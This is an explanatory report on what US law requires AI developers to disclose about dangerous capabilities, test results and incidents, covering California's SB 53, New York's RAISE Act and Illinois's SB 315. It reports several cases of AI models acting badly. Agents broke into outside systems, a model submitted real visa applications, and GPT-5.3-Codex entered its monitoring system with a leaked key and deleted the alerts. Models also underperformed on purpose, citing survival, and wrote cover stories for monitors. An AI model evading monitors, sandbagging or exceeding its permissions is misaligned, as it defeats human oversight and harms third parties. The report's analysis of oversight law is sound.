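# What AI developers in the United States must disclose about dangerous capabilities and safety test results

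## What might a developer discover, and whom might it have to tell?

In the United States, several bodies of law can require an AI developer to disclose what it learns about a dangerous model. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on the most powerful models. Older laws on securities, consumer protection, data breaches and computer crime apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. Congress has passed no general statute on the subject. In the September Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal duty to publish dangerous behavior or alarming new abilities that have not yet led to concrete harm.

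Lawmakers have been debating stronger controls since July 2026. That month OpenAI said that some of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) had bypassed internal controls and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Other disclosures followed, some of them late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public inbox.

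### What testing can turn up

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it acts when it could misbehave. To measure an ability, testers give the model a task that would be dangerous outside the laboratory, such as breaking into a mock company network. They often switch off its safeguards first so that refusals do not hide what it can do. To study conduct, they build a situation in which the model could cheat, lie or get around a restriction, then review what it did. Developers run many of these tests themselves and bring in outside evaluators for others. The result is usually a score or a long transcript that somebody has to interpret, so people can disagree about when a company "discovered" something.

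A *capability finding* shows that a model can do something nobody knew it could do. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A developer that sees its model do this for the first time in a test has a capability finding, even if the model followed its instructions exactly and no one was harmed.

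An *alignment finding* concerns aims or actions that the developer did not intend. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a clear case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model was assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page would not load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and used the real form instead. In May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Filling in a web form takes no great skill, so the concern was that the model used the real one without being told to.

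An incident that harms someone has a victim outside the company. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment, according to Fischer and Presta. One event can fit all of these descriptions. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server during a test has shown a skill, gone beyond its instructions and harmed someone outside the company. The distinctions still matter because most American disclosure law depends on whether there is a victim.

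Specialists often use the word "incident" more widely. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. In October 2026, three federal bodies, among them the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance that defines its own terms. Under the guidance, a "super intelligence control incident" happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines the limits or human oversight its operator had set, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information. The guidance has a separate category for near-misses, and it excludes cases in which an attacker steers the agent, for example with hidden instructions in a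 web page. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, but the guidance doesn't require developers to report one.

Developers publish many of their test results in a *system card*, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, its safeguards and the safety tests used in deciding to release it. Companies began issuing system cards voluntarily. The three state laws require a transparency report at release and let the developer include it in a system card. The card describes the model at about the time of release, and the developer decides much of what goes in. A finding made three months later, or about a model the company keeps for its own use, may never appear in one.

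### Three kinds of duty, and several audiences

Some laws require a company to disclose information without being asked, but only when a specific trigger occurs. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information about them. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The state AI laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency, but they define the term so narrowly that, in Fischer and Presta's assessment, no AI breakout had clearly met it by late November 2026.

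Other laws prohibit companies from misleading people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a developer that misrepresents the safety of its systems, including one that makes reassuring claims while concealing known weaknesses. All three state AI laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as those laws define it, with an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers covered by these state laws cannot rely entirely on silence to avoid misleading anyone, because they must publish information each time they release a new frontier model and are responsible for its accuracy.

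A company may also have to disclose information on request. A prosecutor's subpoena, a regulator's demand or a document request in a lawsuit can cover raw test results and internal messages, subject to limits such as the privilege for confidential legal advice. State AI laws add a little to these powers. New York and Illinois require large developers to name contacts for official inquiries. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from 2028, and its officials may then ask to see the auditor's report, with redactions.

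A developer may have to tell state agencies, federal agencies, investors, customers or injured third parties, and telling one of them seldom discharges a duty to another. For instance, a critical safety incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is exempt from the state's public records law, so investors and customers learn nothing from it. The New York and Illinois statutes expressly make their duties additional to any others. Outsiders affected by an incident are often the last to hear about it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the part of the delay caused by slow detection.

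### The three state laws

California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three statutes and the only one in force in December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists a compulsory shutdown capability and annual outside audits among the provisions lost with that bill. Newsom then convened a working group, and SB 53 was meant to implement its recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch" and said it relied mainly on transparency. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, both using much of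 California's wording.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
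| State body that receives reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |

All three apply to a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the computing threshold. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts, so a developer can cross the threshold by training an existing model further. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) put the number of models above the threshold at a handful in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, which include publishing a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments. A company that only uses, hosts or builds products on somebody else's model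 is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A hospital or bank that deploys a chatbot therefore has to look to the older law.

A developer's home state has little effect on whether these laws apply. The RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and Crowell & Moring reads each of the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state that enacted it.

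Published summaries disagree about New York's thresholds because the act changed after the legislature passed it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) gives the original test, which covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains this procedure, which is standard in New York. For some weeks the signed text differed from the agreed text, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) noted at the time. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, then repealed the original article and substituted California's thresholds. The official code's definitions were revised on April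 3, 2026, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) still listed that revision as current on November 14. The $500 million revenue test therefore applies, and any summary that gives the $100 million computing test is out of date.

Much in these laws depends on the definition of *catastrophic risk*, which is the same in substance in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, in New York's amending bill and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a very large scale: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property losses above $1 billion. In that incident, the model must also be doing at least one of the following:

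- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The New York and Illinois texts also specify that a fall in share value is not property damage.

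A catastrophic risk must meet both parts of the definition, the scale of harm and the conduct. Crowell & Moring and the Future of Privacy Forum each present the two as a single list of alternatives, so that a model that evades its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk however small the potential harm. The stray visa applications might qualify on that reading, but under the statutory wording they do not unless someone can trace a foreseeable path from that behavior to more than 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The conduct requirement also excludes a model whose bad medical advice could kill hundreds of people, if the model was not evading control or doing anything else on the statute's list of conduct.

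### An alarming result with no victim

The central gap Merken and Scarcella identify is that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behavior it finds in testing if there has been no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or event covered by industry-specific rules.

Suppose a developer learns in August that an unreleased model can break into well-defended corporate networks. The test used a mock network, so no personal data leaked and the breach-notification laws do not apply. The company is privately held and is not raising money. The result contradicts none of its public claims, so the FTC has no obvious deception to pursue. The result is also not a critical safety incident under SB 53, since nobody was harmed and the model did not deceive its developer. The company can probably spend the autumn studying the problem without publishing anything.

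For the largest developers, the state laws narrow this gap but do not close it. If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. If it uses the model internally, it must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The public may therefore hear nothing before release. Findings that fall short of catastrophic risk, as the visa episode probably did, can be left out of both documents. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not have to include test results in their transparency reports.

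In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a process for this. The statement is not a statute, and because it concerned incidents, it might not cover a test result alone. Companies also have a reason to disclose little when disclosure is voluntary. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew would help others prevent the next accident, but would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor building a case.

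## What must a developer publish when it releases a model?

The state laws require the largest developers to publish two documents. The first, a frontier AI framework, explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and it stays in force across releases. The second, a transparency report, accompanies each new model and summarizes the results of the company's assessments of that model. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework and only have to publish a short version of the report.

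### The frontier AI framework

All three statutes use almost the same list of ten subjects. Under SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must describe its approach to:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
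- reviewing the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- bringing in third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
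- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

No statute sets a threshold or specifies which safeguards a model needs once it crosses one, so a company could lawfully write an undemanding framework. The company must then follow that framework, and failing to do so is a violation even if everything it told the public was true. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The New York State Senate's amending bill partly counters this by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

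The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the revised framework and a justification. The text does not prohibit the developer from releasing a model under the revised framework before publishing the revisions.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to address both SB 53 and a European code of practice. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for every category except manipulation. In the loss-of-control category, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.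 OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promises to review the framework yearly and log material changes publicly within 30 days, much as SB 53 requires.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Use by the developer's own staff does not count, and neither does giving the model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. A release to a few paying customers probably counts, because the definition sets no minimum number of users.

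Every frontier developer must state seven things: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these is a test result. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its framework;
- their results;
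- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- any other steps it took to fulfill the framework for that model.

The law requires a company to summarize only the assessments it makes under its framework, so the framework largely determines how much the public learns at release. If the framework leaves out a danger, the company may never produce a result that it has to summarize.

The main differences between the states are in timing, detail and penalties.

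| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Content of framework | Developer's approach to ten subjects | The same subjects, "in detail" | As in California |
| Transparency report required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Format of risk summaries | Not specified | Not specified | Machine-readable |
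| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

Illinois appears to require large developers to summarize assessments made under a framework in their transparency reports a year before it requires the framework itself. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start of the framework duty. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets no separate date for transparency reports, so the act's general effective date of January 1, 2027, listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, appears to apply. Large developers should already have a framework for California and New York.

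New York may also add to its list, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can consider regulations requiring developers to publish more, such as information about a critical safety incident after it happens.

### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may black out parts of these documents without an official's prior approval, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the original for five years.

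A developer may seldom need to redact, because the law requires summaries, which leave out details anyway. If a company never includes a dangerous detail in the public version, it arguably has no redaction to explain.

The ban on misleading statements limits such omissions. It applies to every frontier developer and covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it has implemented and followed its framework. These bans apply beyond the required documents, so they should also cover a blog post or an executive's interview. The good-faith exception also requires that the statement was reasonable, so it does not protect an honest but careless claim.

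"Misleading" is broader than "false" and can include a half-truth, which is literally correct but gives the wrong impression because of what it leaves out. For example, a developer might report that its model passed a test for deception but omit a second test that the model failed. Each sentence in the report might be accurate, but the developer could still have broken the law if the omitted result mattered to catastrophic risk.

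### A real system card, item by item

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers some of the seven basic items. It is dated February 5, describes the intended use as long coding tasks with tools, and prohibits customers from using OpenAI's models to break into systems without authorization. It does not list supported languages, kinds of output, or a way to contact the company, so OpenAI would have to publish those separately.

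The card gives much more detail on the items for large developers. OpenAI assessed the model under an older policy, its *Preparedness Framework*, which classes dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Under that policy, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. The card reports assessments in three areas. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and ruled out a High rating for AI self-improvement. It also treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and could not rule it out.

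The results include scores and descriptions of what the model did in particular tests. GPT-5.3-Codex had 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks and succeeded at least once in 12 of them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, did so in eight. In one exercise, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had mistakenly left in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task.

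Four outside evaluators appear in the card:

- Irregular, a security company, measured average success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks and 53% on evading defenses. The model solved none of the problems in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios.
- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave it 0.88 out of 1.00 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo found low rates of covert deception. It also recorded cases in which the model deliberately underperformed, sometimes reasoning about "optimizing for survival".
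- The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours looking for a way around the safeguards and found a single message that often worked if repeated.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking skills and used it to find new software bugs.

OpenAI also describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, suspending accounts and checking the identity of some users. People hired to attack the monitoring system spent 3,526 hours on it. They found six techniques that beat it on every request in a test set, and 132 other cases that it should have blocked but did not. In the card, OpenAI gives only a summary of an internal report on safeguards, explaining that the full version contains details that might help attackers.

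OpenAI could lawfully have published less. It did not have to report its test of whether the model overwrites a user's work, since lost files fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It could probably have given the number of successful attacks without describing the deleted alerts. A developer must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it must publish their findings only if they form part of an assessment under the framework or if leaving them out would mislead.

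Apollo's work shows how uncertain that line can be. OpenAI's card put it under a "research category", separate from the three areas with capability ratings. A lawyer could argue that it was therefore not an assessment under the framework, and that OpenAI could have named Apollo without describing its findings. But a model that underperforms on purpose could hide a dangerous ability from every other test in the card. If OpenAI had reported only the low rates of deception, it would have risked telling a half-truth. The May 2026 framework has a loss-of-control category, so a similar finding would now be harder to leave out.

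The statutes also let a developer leave out what it learns after deployment, because they require a new report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. OpenAI has promised more for models subject to European law. It says it will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting a model's risks has been seriously undermined. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, so California might also be able to enforce this promise, though OpenAI does not clearly promise to make the update public.

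### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release, The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules and therefore SB 53. The allegation concerned the model's High cybersecurity rating, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with that rating, in case the model deceived its developer, hid its abilities or sabotaged safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

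OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, a model needs the safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous". In a note in the system card, OpenAI says that readers could take the wording to require safeguards whenever it used a High-rated model internally, and it promises to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

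Critics disputed that the text was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's reading also has some independent support from before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of a High cyber rating, though it qualified this with "probably".

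The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The card lends this objection some support, since OpenAI says there that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. OpenAI also says that it monitors internal use after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. It would therefore struggle to argue that it had the safeguards, so its defense depends on not having needed them.

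Good faith may not be enough for that defense to succeed. SB 53's exception for honest and reasonable statements applies only to its ban on misleading people. The law has no such exception for a company that breaks its framework because it misunderstood its own wording, although a court would presumably treat an honest mistake as less severe when setting the penalty. The law also doesn't specify who decides what an ambiguous framework means. If courts defer to the company, developers will benefit from writing vague frameworks. If courts hold OpenAI to the ordinary meaning of its words, The Midas Project would have the stronger argument.

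California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating. No penalty over the release appears to have followed. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026).

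In September, The Midas Project made a broader accusation, alleging that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times during the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not give the risk tiers that OpenAI had described in its new framework in May, because OpenAI had rated those models under its Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

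This complaint is weaker for cyberattacks than for loss of control. OpenAI committed to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and the two documents overlap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is close to the definition of Tier 3, so a reader loses little by not seeing the tier number.

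Loss of control has no such substitute because, according to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of it. But in its SB 53 framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of this risk. If OpenAI didn't do this for these models, it may have violated that framework. If it did, it had to publish a summary, and the complaint fails only if that summary appeared in another document.

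The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly the company controlled its experiments.

### Penalties

A large frontier developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. Illinois also penalizes failure to obtain the annual audit. In California, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both states also require large developers to file a statement of their identity, owners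 and contacts, and can charge $1,000 a day if it is missing or false.

New York's penalty limits were originally much higher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives them as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for subsequent ones. On March 27, 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendment that lowered them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

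These sums are small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. At that rate, the company took in California's maximum penalty in under eight minutes and the $3 million maximum in under 24. The total could rise if a court found many violations, but none of the three acts explains how to count them. A court might count a missing risk summary as one violation per model, or as one for each risk category the developer left out.

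Only a state attorney general can sue for the penalties tied to these publication duties, and the penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic transparency report and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

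## What must be reported in confidence to a state agency?

Every frontier developer must confidentially report a critical safety incident to a state agency soon after learning of it. Large frontier developers must also file an internal-use summary, a periodic confidential account of the catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Only California's versions of these duties apply before 2027.

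### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three statutes define the term in the same words. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- a death or physical injury that follows from someone stealing a frontier model's weights, altering them or getting into them without permission;
- harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
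- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Everything on this list except the deception provision requires actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most powerful model in the country, the developer would have no incident to report until somebody was hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and wrecked $200 million worth of computers without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report that either, unless the model had also deceived it. But if a stolen or uncontrolled model does injure someone, the developer must report it, even if there is only one victim and the injury is not serious.

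The statute is less clear about when a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and kills three people before the police step in. Nobody stole the weights, and the model did what its user wanted. The developer's lawyer would say that no catastrophic risk materialized, because the statute defines such a risk by its scale, and three deaths fall far short of that. But the statute requires only "harm" resulting from the risk and sets no minimum. The lawyer's reading follows the definition more closely, but it would let a company avoid telling the state about a chemical attack carried out with its model.

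A capability finding alone is therefore never a critical safety incident, which fits badly with the California legislature's stated purpose. In SB 53's opening findings, lawmakers explain that prompt reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The New York State Senate's amending bill includes a similar finding. Both legislatures nevertheless defined incidents by what a model has done, regardless of its capabilities.

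The category is also tiny compared with the number of incidents companies investigate. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Many of those may be trivial, but according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover even OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, considers the choice of a narrower statute a mistake. The state may now widen the law. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include broader incident reporting, and the announcement refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments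 and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

### When a model deceives its developer

The deception provision is the only one that can require a report of an alignment finding that has harmed nobody. It has six elements, and the developer has to report only if all of them are present:

1. The model is a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models but do not require them.
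2. It used "deceptive techniques", which the statutes do not define. A model that switches off a monitor in plain view has probably not deceived anyone. One that forges the monitor's log has.
3. It used them against its developer. Lying to a customer or an outside testing laboratory does not count.
4. It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that exaggerates the quality of its work has lied to the developer, but probably not for this purpose.
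5. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.
6. The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Researchers who study deception set up situations meant to elicit it from a model. Without the exclusion for evaluations, a developer might have to file a report whenever such a test worked. But the exclusion applies only if the test was designed to elicit "this behavior", so it arguably does not apply when a model deceives its developer during a test of something else.

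The hacking exercise in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is a borderline case. The model deleted security alerts that its own activity had set off, in a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI might therefore have trouble relying on the exclusion. It could still argue that the alerts were part of the exercise, not of OpenAI's oversight of the model, and that the episode did not demonstrate any greater risk of catastrophe.

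The risk element leaves the developer the most discretion. The statutory phrase is deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is arguably broader than the wording in the law firm Davis Polk's summary of the New York law, deception that "materially increases catastrophic risks". The firm's wording requires the deception itself to make a disaster more likely, while the statute may also cover deception that reveals an existing risk. A model that fools its monitors for the first time would often meet this broader test, since it shows that the monitoring is weaker than the developer thought. But the statutes do not specify a baseline for the increase, and the developer makes the first judgment.

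According to researchers cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. If a model did this during ordinary work, the duty to report would probably depend on whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A company could reasonably argue that one odd transcript is weak evidence of that, but this would be harder to argue about a pattern of such transcripts.

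### Deadlines and contents

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Event that starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | The developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
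| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |

New York's entries come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Illinois entries come from the engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website, an earlier version of the signed act. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms the 72-hour deadline and both recipients in the enacted law. The engrossed bill sets a 2028 date only for the framework and the audit, although a sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* seems to postpone incident reports until then.

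When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, engineers find that a model has forged its activity logs to hide work from its monitors, and on March 20 a company committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident. If the logs alone supported a reasonable belief that such an incident had occurred, the reports to New York and Illinois were due on March 4. California's deadline was March 16 if the company "discovered" the incident when it found the forged logs, or April 4 if it discovered the incident when the committee reached its conclusion.

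SB 53 does not settle which reading is right, so a company that wants more time has a reason to investigate slowly. New York's "reasonable belief" test removes much of that incentive. New York's law joins its two starting points with "or" and has no rule on which prevails. The earlier one presumably applies, since otherwise a company could postpone the deadline indefinitely by never making a formal determination.

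In an emergency, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Davis Polk describes this as a shorter deadline for the ordinary report. Another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, treats it as a separate duty and says that the developer must still report to the New York office within 72 hours. The second reading is safer for a company to follow because the two provisions name different recipients. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. If a model's new ability puts lives in danger but nothing on the statutory list has happened, the developer does not have to notify anyone under this rule.

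California's reporting form has to ask for very little:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

SB 53 does not require the developer to attach logs or test results, or to explain the incident's cause, whom it affected or what the developer has done since. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. The reporting provision requires Cal OES to review what developers send but gives it no express power to demand the underlying evidence. Singer and colleagues list how officials triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. Triage will be difficult if officials have only the date and a one-paragraph description of an incident.

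The state's portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, accepts confidential incident reports from members of the public as well as from developers. An outside victim who thinks a company has wrongly decided that it has nothing to report can therefore go to the state directly. Cal OES may review reports from the public but does not have to.

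### The internal-use summary

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that other schedule and informs Cal OES in writing, while in New York the state's office must agree to it. The Illinois bill also requires the agency's agreement, but it is somewhat unclear whether that applies to the schedule or only to later updates.

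A worrying test result is most likely to reach a state official before release through this channel, because no incident has to occur first. But the word "any" means that the provision requires a summary only of assessments that exist, and does not itself require the company to make one. The pressure to make one comes from the company's framework, which must cover internal use and which the company has to follow. If the framework provides for an assessment only when a model crosses a certain capability threshold, there may be nothing to summarize in a quarter when no model crosses it.

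The company also chooses the method, the depth and most of the contents. The statutes require a transparency report to summarize the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but they contain no such list for internal use. Leaving out a bad result would still be risky, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements.

"Internal use" has no definition either. Employees who write code with an unreleased model are clearly using it, but it is less clear whether a model is in use while it is being trained or tested. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a company could argue that testing is development and that its risks do not belong in the summary. Others could respond that an agent working on the company's own computers is in use, whatever the purpose.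 If the company's argument prevailed, the summary could omit the risks from some of the most dangerous periods, when developers test a model with its safeguards off.

The timing is also loose. A company could assess a new model in early January, give it to all its staff the next day and send the summary at the end of March. Its framework must cover a review before extensive internal use, but the company does not have to tell the state about that review when it happens.

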